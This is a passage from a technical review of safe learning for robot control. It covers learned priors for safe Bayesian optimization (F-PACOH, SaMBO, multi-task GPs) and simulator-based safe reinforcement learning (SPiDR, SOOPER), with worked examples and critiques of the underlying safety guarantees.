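| Adaptive, constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
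| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The learned features reduced the error by 42% without wind and by 35% in a 4.2 m/s wind, compared with constant features. The reduction was only 22 to 23% in the steady winds beyond the training range, but 43% in the varying wind. Features trained on a different drone, with about half the weight, were almost as good.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the controller is exponentially stable and robust to imperfect learning. This kind of guarantee tolerates wrong features better than Lew and colleagues' does, because the controller continually corrects the errors it has already made. But it provides no certified safe set. Neural-Fly follows a given path and does not check in advance whether the drone will stay within a constraint. The drone flew through gates with a clearance of about 10 cm in wind of around 3 m/s. In 12.1 m/s wind, its root-mean-square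 error was 9.4 cm, nearly as large as that clearance.

### Testing the learned space on the new system

Tests on held-out systems can show whether the features suit the population that produced the training data, but checking whether they suit the new system requires data from that system.

Suppose a learned space for the pendulum contains friction proportional to velocity but no air drag, because all the earlier pendulums moved slowly. The new pendulum has a drag of 0.1 ψ̇|ψ̇|. The learner takes 100 measurements at speeds of up to 0.5 rad/s, with noise of 0.1 rad/s². In that range, the drag differs from the best-fitting straight line by at most 0.006 rad/s². Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 10,000 measurements, so the fit looks perfect. At 5 rad/s, the band of three standard deviations is only ±0.5 rad/s², but the prediction is wrong by 2.3 rad/s². If a plan relied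 on momentum to carry the rod back upright, the rod would not get there.

A learner that expands its range gradually can detect the missing term early. At 2 rad/s, the prediction is already wrong by 0.33 rad/s², more than three times the noise, so a handful of measurements there would reveal the error. However, as with any GP whose kernel is fixed, surprising data do not widen the band of Kassraie and colleagues or the ellipsoid of Lew and colleagues. A separate test is needed to compare new measurements with the band and stop the expansion when they disagree. As a partial remedy, Lew and colleagues suggest watching for large swings in the coefficients and resetting them to the prior. This cannot help if the feature is missing, because no choice of coefficients then describes the new system.

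## Transferring whole priors and source data in safe Bayesian optimization

A GP with an ordinary kernel can approximate effects that features learned from earlier tasks leave out, but it learns more slowly. *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches in a method called F-PACOH, which learns a GP's mean and kernel from earlier tasks and pulls both back towards an ordinary GP where earlier data are missing. A later method, SaMBO, uses these priors for safe Bayesian optimization. Other researchers put the old and new measurements into one joint GP instead of using a separate prior.

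### A learned mean and a learned kernel

In F-PACOH, a neural network computes the prior mean m(x). A second network, Φ, turns each input into a list of features, and the kernel is a squared exponential in those features:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²)

If Φ places two inputs close together, a measurement at one narrows the band at the other. The learned function can therefore vary quickly in one part of the range and slowly in another, whereas an ordinary squared exponential kernel has the same lengthscale everywhere.

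A learned prior mean can also certify settings before the first trial, which the zero mean in the pendulum example could not. Suppose earlier pendulums had safety margins near 15 degrees at a gain of 0.4, and the learned prior has a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 4 degrees there. A band of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from 7 to 23 degrees, so the gain counts as safe even though nobody has tried it on the new pendulum.

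### What the loss rewards and penalizes

F-PACOH trains both networks, together with s and ℓ, by minimizing the average over the n earlier tasks of

−(1/Tᵢ) ln Z(Dᵢ) + (1/√n + 1/(nTᵢ)) E[KL(p(h_X) ‖ p₀(h_X))].

Here Dᵢ contains the Tᵢ measurements from task i, and Z(Dᵢ) is the probability density that the learned prior assigns to them. If r is the vector of differences between the measurements and the prior mean, and K is their kernel matrix with the noise variance added to the diagonal, then

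ln Z = −½ rᵀK⁻¹r − ½ ln det K − (Tᵢ/2) ln 2π.

The first term penalizes measurements that the prior makes unlikely, and the second penalizes a prior that is wider than necessary.

The other half of the loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the learned prior p with a fixed GP p₀, called the hyper-prior, which has zero mean and a squared exponential kernel. The comparison uses the two GPs' joint distributions for the function values h_X at a small set of inputs X. Each training step uses a new set, usually ten inputs from the task's own data and ten drawn at random from the whole domain.

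The random inputs restore uncertainty where past data are missing. Suppose no earlier pendulum ran at a gain above 2. The likelihood then does not depend on where Φ places higher gains, and the network may place a gain of 3 very close to a gain of 0, with a correlation of 0.99. One accurate measurement at 0 would shrink the standard deviation at 3 to √(1 − 0.99²), or 14% of its prior value. Under a hyper-prior with a lengthscale of 1, the two gains are almost uncorrelated. The KL divergence for this pair is about 2, and it grows without limit as the learned correlation approaches 1. Because the random inputs keep producing such pairs, training pushes the two gains apart again.

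The weight of the KL term depends mostly on the number of earlier tasks. It is 0.33 for ten tasks with ten measurements each and 0.22 for 20 tasks with 400 each. The number of inputs in X matters too, because the KL divergence can only grow as inputs are added, while the likelihood term is an average per measurement.

The KL term penalizes overconfidence less than caution. At a single input, it is 1.8 when the prior's standard deviation is a tenth of the hyper-prior's, and 47 when it is ten times the hyper-prior's. If a few earlier tasks happen to agree closely, the likelihood is higher for a small s, and the KL term penalizes that choice only mildly. Since s is one number for the whole domain, the prior then becomes narrower everywhere.

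Rothfuss and colleagues compared F-PACOH with its predecessor PACOH, which penalizes unusual network weights instead of unusual functions. Both learned from ten tasks with ten measurements each. PACOH's uncertainty bands shrank across the whole domain after a few measurements, and much of the true function lay outside them. An ordinary GP's bands were too wide, while F-PACOH's were close to calibrated after both one and eight measurements. In six optimization problems, three of them with machine-learning software, F-PACOH also found better solutions than the other methods, several of which stopped improving early. None of these problems had a safety constraint. Rothfuss and colleagues do not expect F-PACOH to work well with more than about 50 inputs, because random points then cover the domain too thinly.

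### Choosing the hyper-prior from earlier data

F-PACOH still leaves the choice of hyper-prior to the user. Where earlier data are missing, the learned prior is only as cautious as the hyper-prior, so an overconfident hyper-prior makes the bands too narrow there. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore use the earlier tasks to choose the hyper-prior's lengthscale and variance. Their method, SaMBO, scores each candidate pair in two ways.

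The calibration score tests whether the bands are wide enough. The program gives a GP the first t measurements of an earlier task and predicts the remaining ones. For each of 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, it checks whether the band contains at least the stated share of them. The score is the fraction of levels that pass, averaged over every t and every task, using each task's data in both original and reverse order. The sharpness score is the average predicted standard deviation at the same held-out points. SaMBO looks for the pair with the lowest sharpness score among those with a calibration score of 1. For the objective, a calibration score of 0.95 is enough, because a mistake there wastes time but breaks nothing.

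A score of exactly 1 is a much stricter requirement than calibration. With 20 tasks of 400 measurements each, every level must pass in all 15,960 splits. In the last split of each task, only one measurement remains, so even the 80% band must contain it. The probability that a perfectly calibrated GP does so in all 20 tasks is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The rule therefore selects bands wider than calibration requires, which favours safety, but it can test them only at settings that the earlier runs visited.

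### The frontier search

Each score takes thousands of GP predictions, so testing a fine grid of lengthscales and variances would be slow. Rothfuss and colleagues use a frontier search to avoid most of these tests. A larger variance or a shorter lengthscale widens the band, which raises the average standard deviation and usually the calibration score too.

Suppose a lengthscale of 0.5 with a variance of 2 passes the calibration test. The search can then discard a lengthscale of 0.3 with a variance of 3, since that pair would also pass but give wider bands. If the first pair fails instead, the search can discard a lengthscale of 0.8 with a variance of 1.5, which would fail too. Every test removes a corner of the search region, and the remaining candidates lie between a frontier of pairs that passed and a frontier of pairs that failed. The next test divides the largest rectangle between the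 two frontiers.

The search needs at most 81 tests to bring the error in sharpness within a sixteenth of its largest possible value, while a grid needs 289. Rothfuss and colleagues ran only 20 tests, for which their theorem guarantees no better than a quarter of that value, but in their example the search was already very close to the optimum.

A shorter lengthscale does not always raise the calibration score. If the prior variance is smaller than the variance of the data, a longer lengthscale can improve calibration, because predictions then return more slowly to a prior that is too narrow. Rothfuss and colleagues avoid this problem by standardizing the data and searching only variances between 1 and 6.

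SaMBO runs the frontier search separately for the objective and the constraint. It then trains one F-PACOH prior for each, with the selected GP as the hyper-prior, and passes both priors to an existing safe optimizer, either SafeOpt or GoOSE. GoOSE expands the certified set only towards settings that might improve the objective. The user still has to supply the noise level, which Rothfuss and colleagues estimate by repeating the same trial.

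The calibration test applies to the ordinary GP, but the optimizer uses the learned one. The algorithm doesn't check that F-PACOH's mean and kernel preserve the calibration, so safety depends on the KL term keeping the two GPs similar where it matters. There is also no theorem bounding the probability of a violation on the new task. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that SaMBO may be unsafe with too little earlier data or with earlier tasks that differ systematically from the new one.

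### SaMBO on test functions and a precision robot

Rothfuss and colleagues tested SaMBO on two families of two-dimensional functions and on a robot that positions silicon wafers for inspection. On the robot, SaMBO tunes three controller gains, one for position and two for velocity, to reduce the position error while keeping vibration below a limit. Each task is a movement of a different length, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, because the robot responds differently to the same gains at different scales.

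| Problem | Settings to tune | Earlier tasks | Measurements per task | Earlier measurements in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelback function with random waves | 2 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Random Eggholder functions | 2 | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Linear-motion robot | 3 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

The earlier data came from SafeOpt runs and contained only safe settings. Rothfuss and colleagues chose cautious lengthscales for those runs by hand, so SaMBO could choose safe hyperparameters automatically for the new task only after they had found them for the earlier ones.

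They then tuned at least four new tasks per problem, with five runs on each. SaMBO approached the best safe setting much faster than SafeOpt and GoOSE on the test functions, the simulated robot and the real robot. After 100 trials on the Camelback problem, GoOSE was still more than 0.1 from the optimal value, while GoOSE with SaMBO's prior was within about 0.02, even with only ten earlier tasks. Doubling the number of earlier tasks helped more than doubling the number of measurements in each, whereas the recovery theorem for Meta-KeL depended mainly on the number of measurements per task.

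SafeOpt and GoOSE used the lengthscales and variances that the frontier search found, so the difference in speed comes only from the learned mean and kernel. It does not include anything the search saved compared with setting the hyperparameters by hand. Since the search favours wide bands, a well-tuned SafeOpt might have been faster.

No run broke a constraint, whether it used the learned priors or an ordinary GP with searched hyperparameters, so the priors improved speed without a visible loss of safety. A separate test on the robot problem supports the hyperparameter search. Rothfuss and colleagues ran GoOSE for 200 trials with each pair of lengthscale and variance on a grid, and every pair with a calibration score of 1 stayed safe. Some other pairs led to violations. The scores plotted for the grid all lie between 0.998 and 1, so a slightly looser threshold would have admitted these pairs.

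As with the runs by Tonini and colleagues, the absence of violations is weak evidence. The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs, because the five runs on each task share the same constraint. If 53% of all new tasks led to a violation, four tasks in a row would still be safe one time in twenty. The robot was nevertheless a demanding case. Its constraint depends on the strongest vibration in a range of frequencies, so it has a kink where a different frequency becomes the strongest. Functions with kinks have no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so the usual safety theorem would not have applied even to the ordinary GP.

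Computing is a small burden compared with running the trials. With 20 tasks of 400 measurements, the frontier search took 95 seconds and the F-PACOH training about four minutes. More settings to tune would be a greater problem than more data. In a larger domain, the earlier measurements are sparser, so the learned prior resembles the hyper-prior in most places and the optimizer learns almost as slowly as it would with the hyper-prior. Rothfuss and colleagues say they know of no safe Bayesian optimization method that has succeeded on a high-dimensional problem with a safety constraint.

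### One GP for the old and the new system

SaMBO needs many earlier tasks to tell what they have in common. An engineer with just one earlier system, or one simulator, can instead treat its function and the new one as two outputs of a single GP. The simplest joint kernel is

cov(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x′)) = Bᵢⱼ k(x, x′),

where i and j are each either the earlier or the new system. The kernel k describes how quickly both functions vary. The matrix B contains the variance of each function and their covariance, from which the correlation is ρ = B₁₂/√(B₁₁B₂₂). If ρ is zero, the earlier data have no effect on predictions for the new system. If ρ is 1, the two functions have the same shape, and a measurement of one is as useful as a measurement of the other.

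A hierarchical version treats the new function as the earlier one plus an independent residual. If k_s is the earlier function's kernel and k_r is the residual's, the covariance is k_s within the earlier system and between the two systems, and k_s + k_r within the new one. The earlier function serves as a nominal model, except that the GP learns it from data and accounts for its uncertainty. The correlation between the two functions at any one setting is √(k_s/(k_s + k_r)), so underestimating the residual variance has the same effect as overestimating the correlation.

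Joint GPs require a lot of computation when there are many tasks. For the robot's 8,000 earlier measurements, a joint GP would have to factor one matrix with 8,000 rows. F-PACOH instead factors 20 matrices with 400 rows each, which takes 1/400 as many operations.

### Reaching a separate safe region

A learner with a joint GP can find safe settings that no single-task method could certify. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove why a learner with an ordinary GP stays near its starting point. Far from all measurements, the GP's confidence band is as wide as it was before any data, so its lower edge is below the safety threshold.

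In their example, a function of one variable has two safe regions more than 0.7 apart, and the learner starts with ten measurements in one of them. Their theorem shows that a GP with a Matérn kernel and a learned lengthscale of 0.126 cannot certify anything more than 0.56 from the nearest measurement. This limit grows slowly as the learner collects data. At 60 measurements it is about 0.68, which is still too short to cross the gap, and in practice the GP did not get even that far.

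Measurements from an earlier system can let the learner reach the second region if some of them were taken there. The joint GP then predicts safe values in that region for the new system as well, with a band narrow enough to certify some settings. After trying one of these settings, the learner can expand the certified set from there as usual.

Li and colleagues tested this in safe active learning, where the aim is to learn a function accurately over the whole safe region instead of finding its best setting. They used a band of two standard deviations. The table gives the average number of separate safe regions that each method explored.

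| Method | Random functions, 1 input | Random functions, 2 inputs | Branin function, 2 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical joint GP, source part fixed | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Hierarchical joint GP, all settings refitted | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 |
| More general joint GP | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| SaMBO-style prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Ordinary GP | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

The joint GPs certified much more of the safe area, and their rate of wrongly certified settings stayed low. But the test conditions favoured the joint GPs, because Li and colleagues kept only problems in which each separate safe region of the new function had a safe counterpart in the earlier one. The SaMBO-style prior was at a disadvantage because it learned from a single earlier task, and Li and colleagues note that meta-learning usually needs several tasks to separate what they share from what is specific to each.

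Li and colleagues also used data from real engines, with a limit on temperature. The largest problem was to model one engine's emissions from 13 inputs, given 500 measurements from a related engine. The hierarchical GPs covered the safe set with far fewer new measurements than an ordinary GP, and their error rates were similar or lower. The more general joint GP, which has more hyperparameters to fit, was at first overconfident about safety. Its false certifications fell only after 100 new measurements and a second refit.

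Li and colleagues sped up the calculation by fitting the earlier engine's hyperparameters once and reusing the corresponding part of the matrix factorization. The last training round took 19 seconds, compared with 503 seconds for refitting everything and 4,358 seconds for the more general kernel. This shortcut prevents new data from correcting those hyperparameters. The hierarchical form also cannot represent two unrelated functions exactly, because the correlation between them reaches zero only if the residual variance becomes infinite.

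### A correlation set too high

The mechanism that certifies a distant safe region can also certify a dangerous one. Suppose an earlier pendulum's safety margin at a gain of 4 was accurately measured as 15 degrees, and the new pendulum has data only near a gain of 0. Both margin functions have a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 10 degrees. At a gain of 4, the joint GP then predicts a margin of 15ρ for the new pendulum, with a standard deviation of 10√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the assumed correlation between the two pendulums' margins.

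| Assumed correlation | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower edge of band (β = 2) | Stated risk that the gain is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9.0° | 8.0° | −7.0° | 13% |
| 0.80 | 12.0° | 6.0° | 0.0° | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 14.3° | 3.1° | 8.0° | 0.0003% |

If the true correlation is 0.6 but the engineer assumes 0.95, the algorithm certifies the gain and estimates the risk at about one in 400,000, when the actual risk is 13%. The algorithm certifies this gain at any assumed correlation of 0.8 or more.

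Small datasets give poor estimates of the correlation. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, show that if N settings have measurements from both systems, the variance of the estimate is at least

(1 − ρ²)² / (N(1 + ρ²)).

If the true correlation is 0.6 and there are ten shared settings, the standard error of the estimated correlation is at least 0.17. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate will exceed 0.8 about one time in eight. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 120 shared settings.

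The estimates are worse if the two systems have measurements at different settings, because the estimated correlation then depends on the GP's interpolation. In one of their runs, with five new and eight earlier measurements, a standard fit estimated the correlations with two earlier tasks as +1.00 and −0.95, although both were 0.8. They repeated the test on one function with five inputs and another with six, again with two earlier tasks and true correlations of 0.8, and with eight measurements per task. Each row of the table summarizes ten runs.

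| Function | New measurements at settings used earlier | Average estimate | Runs with a wrong sign | Runs with estimates at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 0 of 8 | 0.11 | 70% | 20% |
| | 4 of 8 | 0.47 | 40% | 20% |
| | 8 of 8 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 0 of 8 | 0.15 | 70% | 60% |
| | 4 of 8 | 0.43 | 40% | 30% |
| | 8 of 8 | 0.49 | 30% | 10% |

Hvarfner and colleagues recommend repeating some of the earlier settings, fitting a separate mean and scale for each task, and ruling out negative correlations. Their experiments had no safety constraint, and two of these remedies help less when there is one. If an earlier task is irrelevant, ruling out negative correlations leaves the estimates divided between 0 and +1, and an estimate of +1 is the most dangerous error a safe learner can make. The learner can also repeat earlier settings only inside the certified set,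 so the joint kernel applies a correlation estimated near the starting point to regions where the new system has no data.

### Widening the band for an uncertain correlation

Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, treat the correlation between tasks as unknown rather than relying on one estimate, and widen the confidence band to account for the uncertainty. They start with a probability distribution over correlation matrices and update it as data arrive, approximating the result with random samples because it has no exact formula. They then select a set of matrices that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and multiply the band's width by a factor γ that covers the largest standard deviation any matrix in the set could give.

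γ² is the largest eigenvalue of Σ′⁻¹Σ″, where Σ′ is the matrix used for predictions and Σ″ is the matrix that defines the edge of the set. In the pendulum example, suppose the GP uses a correlation of 0.95 but values down to 0.6 remain plausible. Then γ² = (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.95) = 8, so the standard deviation at a gain of 4 rises from 3.1 to 8.8 degrees. The lower edge of the band falls from 8.0 to −3.4 degrees, so the algorithm no longer certifies that gain. The factor also widens the band around the new pendulum's own measurements, which slows exploration there.

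A wrong correlation shifts the prediction too, and the theorem has a second term for this. It multiplies the standard deviation by

γ√β + 2λ‖y‖/σ,

where √β is the multiplier for a known correlation, ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of all measurements, σ is the noise level, and λ, which is at least 1, depends on the set of plausible matrices. The second term is enormous for accurate sensors. For the three trials in the first pendulum example, ‖y‖ is 25 and σ is 0.1, so the term is at least 500. A band of 500 standard deviations would certify nothing.

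In their simulations, Lübsen and colleagues set λ to zero. They argue that the theorem protects every task even though only the real system has to be safe, and that the full band would be too conservative. They also fix √β at 2 and adjust the remaining hyperparameters until optimization without the earlier tasks is safe. The tested band therefore allows for uncertainty about the width but not about the prediction. If the earlier pendulum's margin had been 20 degrees instead of 15, this band would certify a gain of 4 with a lower edge of 1.3 degrees. With a true correlation of 0.6, the risk would be 6.7%, about three times the 2.3% that a band of two standard deviations is meant to allow.

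The simulations concern the lasers that synchronize the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. Each laser has a controller with two gains, which are tuned to reduce timing errors without exceeding a limit. One simulation stood in for the real system, and two others, with altered models of the disturbances, served as easier-to-evaluate approximations. Each trial on the first simulation came with 15 evaluations of the approximations, which could be in unsafe regions.

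With two lasers, the method found the best gains at every level of mismatch that Lübsen and colleagues tried, though it needed more trials when the approximations were less accurate. With five lasers and model parameters up to 10% off, it found better gains in fewer trials than a method similar to SafeOpt and an earlier line-search method. Each step took about twice as long to compute as with an ordinary joint GP. Lübsen and colleagues do not report the number of constraint violations, so the results show that the approximations speed up tuning but not how well the widened band protects the system.

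## Simulators and cautious policies as priors

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a few controller gains, but many robots run on neural networks with thousands of parameters or more. Engineers train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) by trial and error. They usually train it in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. The simulator can then serve as prior knowledge for learning on the real robot. It provides a nominal model, and if its error has a known limit, engineers can also use it to train a cautious policy that is safe to start from and fall back on.

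Methods of this kind usually assign every step a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and define safety as keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a budget d. Many of them discount later costs, multiplying a cost t steps into the episode by wᵗ, where the discount factor w is slightly below 1. A budget is a weaker requirement than never letting a pendulum fall. For example, if a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 10, one episode in ten may end in a crash.

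### From a simulator to a set of models

Let μ₀(x, a) be the simulator's prediction of the next state after action a in state x. If the engineer knows a limit u(x, a) on the error of this prediction, the real system belongs to the set

F₀ = {all f with |f(x, a) − μ₀(x, a)| ≤ u(x, a) for every x and a}.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects this set to the assumptions behind GPs. If the residual f − μ₀ has a norm of at most B, its value at any input z is at most B√k(z, z), so the GP's confidence band before any data is a set of this form. The reverse does not hold, because an error can stay within the limit u everywhere and still have an infinite norm, as x² does on a bounded range. Knowing u is therefore enough to judge a policy in advance, but not to guarantee a confidence band that narrows with data.

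A policy that meets the budget for every model in F₀ also meets it on the real system, and can serve as a backup policy. For example, suppose the simulated rod weighs 0.1 kg and the engineer trusts this figure to within 50%. The backup must then balance every rod from 0.05 to 0.15 kg. The heaviest needs 0.74 newton-metres per radian of tilt, so a well-damped controller that applies 0.8 is strong enough. If the real rod weighs 0.2 kg, it needs 0.98 and will fall. Further simulation cannot reveal this mistake, because the simulator relies only on the engineer's assumptions.

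The set F₀ is also larger than any range of masses. A wrong mass causes errors that follow a pattern, whereas a model in F₀ may err in the most harmful direction at every state. A policy that is safe for all of F₀ must therefore be more cautious than one that is safe for every mass in the range.

### Training a cautious policy in simulation

The usual way to prepare a policy for a robot whose dynamics are uncertain is domain randomization, which trains the policy on many simulators with random masses, frictions and motor strengths. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) shows that keeping the average simulated cost within the budget does not make the policy safe. In its example, two actions can lead to a state that is both rewarding and costly. The probabilities of reaching that state are 50% and 51% in every simulator, but 51% and 52% in reality. If the budget just covers the riskier action in simulation,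 the trained policy takes that action and exceeds the budget in reality. With a discount factor of w = 0.99, the budget would be 50.5 and the real cost 51.5. A smaller simulator error reduces the excess but does not eliminate it.

They prove that the real cost is at most

average simulated cost + (w/(1 − w)) L × average of D(x, a),

where D measures how far the simulated next states are from the real ones, and L is how steeply the expected future cost can change from one state to another. With w = 0.99, the factor w/(1 − w) is 99, because an error in one step affects all the steps after it. If training adds the worst-case value of this term to the cost of every step, any policy that still meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality.

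Computing D would require data from the real system. SPiDR replaces the whole term with λυ(x, a), where υ is the variance of the next state across n randomized simulators, summed over the state variables. The trained policy then avoids situations where the simulators disagree. A second theorem shows that D is at most a multiple of υ plus terms for the number of simulators and for the distance between the simulators and reality. Adding more simulators does not shrink the distance term.

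The bound is also too loose to use. Eight simulators were enough in the tests, but with eight simulators and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone exceeds the largest possible distance between two states. That term also grows with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions.

Disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose an engineer randomizes the pendulum's mass but leaves out friction. With no torque, the mass cancels and every simulator predicts the same motion, so υ is zero apart from any simulated noise, but at 3 rad/s the missing friction causes an error of about 4 rad/s². The theorem excludes such cases by assuming a minimum spread between the predictions.

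In the experiments, the penalty worked better than this theory would suggest. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six simulated tasks. In one of them, a race car task whose training simulators ignored tyre forces that the test simulator included, it was the only one of four methods to stay within the budget. On a real remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, plain domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

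Simpler remedies were not enough. Widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe in a simulated transfer. Training with a lower budget reduced the real car's cost, but not enough. Even a budget of zero failed, because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met it.

The user still has to choose λ. The recommended procedure is to start on the real system with the largest plausible value and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe only if that value is large enough, and the later trials are a form of safe exploration without a certificate.

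### Four assumptions and a pessimistic cost

A policy that is cautious enough for every plausible robot is usually slow on the actual one. SOOPER, the method that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose, keeps such a policy as a backup and learns a better one from real data. Its theorems rest on four assumptions:

- The noise in each step is Gaussian, independent and of constant variance.
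- The next state, the reward and the cost change no faster than known limits allow.
- Each component of the dynamics has a norm of at most B, which the user knows.
- The backup policy meets the budget for every model in F₀, and from every state its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The last condition is hard to meet because the learner may hand over control in states the backup would never have entered. For example, a backup that always drives slowly must also be able to recover from a high-speed skid.

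After n episodes, the plausible models are those in F₀ that also lie within every confidence band so far. SOOPER needs the highest expected cost that the backup could incur under any of them. Searching through all these models is intractable, so it simulates the backup on the GP's mean prediction and adds a penalty λ‖σₙ‖ to the cost of each step. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is an upper limit on the true cost if

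λ = C (w/(1 − w)) (1 + √m) β/σ,

where C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel's maximum, m is the number of state variables and σ is the noise level.

With C = 1, w = 0.99, two state variables, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 4,780. The penalty then exceeds the highest possible cost of a step unless the model's standard deviation is below 0.0002, which would take more than 200,000 measurements at the same point. With a λ this large, the learner would hand over to the backup almost immediately in every episode.

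### When the backup takes over

Before each step, the new policy proposes an action a. SOOPER carries it out only if

cost so far + wᵗ Q(x, a) < d,

where Q(x, a) is the pessimistic expected cost of taking this action and following the backup from then on. Otherwise, the backup takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 10 and w = 0.99. After 50 steps, the cost so far is 4 and Q is 8, so the sum is 4 + 0.605 × 8 = 8.8 and the new policy continues. Ten steps later, the cost so far is 5 and Q is 10. The sum is now 10.5, and the backup takes over.

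If an action passes the test, the learner can hand over to the backup right after it and, on average, stay within the remaining budget. The learner can therefore enter states that the backup would avoid, as long as the backup could still get out of them within that budget. Koller and colleagues used a similar principle when they required every planned path to end in a safe set.

There is a counterexample to the safety theorem, which states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode stays within d. Suppose a crash costs 100, the budget d is 10, and the new policy steers past a row of obstacles with a 9% risk of hitting each one because of random noise. The backup policy would stop the car at no cost. Passing one obstacle has an expected cost of 9, so the rule allows it. If the car gets through, its cost so far is still zero, so the rule allows the next obstacle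 too. After eight obstacles, the chance of a crash is 53% and the expected cost, ignoring the discount, is 53, more than five times the budget.

The rule counts costs that have occurred but not risks that the car took without crashing. The proof by Wendl and colleagues bounds the expected cost of handing over at any given step, but a handover is more likely after bad luck, when the remaining cost is higher than expected. Counting each risk against the budget when the car takes it, whether or not a crash follows, would close this gap. The gap disappears if the dynamics have no noise, and it matters less when costs build up gradually than when a single event uses up the budget.

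The discount also weakens the guarantee. With w = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work constraints that hold at individual states with high probability.

### Learning to avoid the handover

SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would hand control to the backup. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the backup would still earn. If the backup would earn 20 from that point but a route that avoids the handover earns 35, training favours that route. Because the policy can no longer gain by violating the constraint in the model, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the problem without handling the constraint separately.

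Wendl and colleagues tested a version without these early endings on a simulated cart with a pole and on the race car. The new policy in this version kept proposing unsafe behaviour, while the full method used the backup less and less often.

The training reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so the learner collects data that enlarge the set of safe policies. A second theorem bounds the regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. This regret grows at most in proportion to γ^(7/2)√N, where γ is again the information gain.

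For the average loss per episode to tend to zero, γ must grow more slowly than N^(1/7). With a Matérn kernel and ν = 5/2, γ grows as N^(1/6) even for a single input, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for that kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, γ grows only as a power of ln N, so the average loss tends to zero.

### Neural networks in place of the kernel band

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the GPs with an ensemble of neural networks, all trained on the same data, and used the spread of the networks' predictions as σₙ. They report that this gave reliable uncertainty estimates, but there is no proof that the real system lies within some multiple of the spread. Networks with the same structure and data can agree on a wrong prediction, just as simulators without friction do. Wendl and colleagues also learned the reward and cost functions, which the main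 proofs treat as known. The experiments therefore test the switching rule and the training scheme, but not the version of SOOPER that the guarantee covers.

| Test | Where the backup came from | Result for the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | simulators with altered dynamics | as good as or better than other methods that met the budget |
| Cart and pole, seen through images | simulator with altered dynamics | near-optimal reward |
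| Point robot among obstacles | 2 million recorded steps | higher reward than all other methods |
| Real race car | physics-based simulator | about twice the backup's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded steps | near-optimal reward |

Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in all these tests. The five simulated tasks were the cart and pole, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a point robot and the race car. They trained the backups with SPiDR, mostly on simulators with different motor strengths, lengths or friction. For the race car, they again used a training model without tyre forces. SAILR, an earlier method with a backup, started from the same policies, as did two standard algorithms that enforce constraints only by the end of training.

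In the image test, the learner received three 64 × 64 greyscale pictures at a time. It predicted the features that an already trained vision network extracted from them, rather than the pictures themselves, so the prior supplied the image processing as well as the backup.

The real car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing its actions 60 times per second, with delays in both the motors and the position measurements. In five training runs, it learned to earn about twice the backup's reward. Hitting a tyre used an amount of the budget equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle touch used little. For the second test, Wendl and colleagues recorded about ten minutes of driving with the simulator-trained policy and trained a new backup from these data alone.

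### Exploring first, and sampling whole models

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same group at ETH Zurich, explores before it optimizes for the task. It starts from a set of policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it picks the safe policy whose path is most uncertain, regardless of reward. As its model improves, it can certify more policies as safe. After this exploration phase, it looks for the most rewarding safe policy. Its theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy at the end but allows poor performance until then, whereas SOOPER's regret bound covers every episode.

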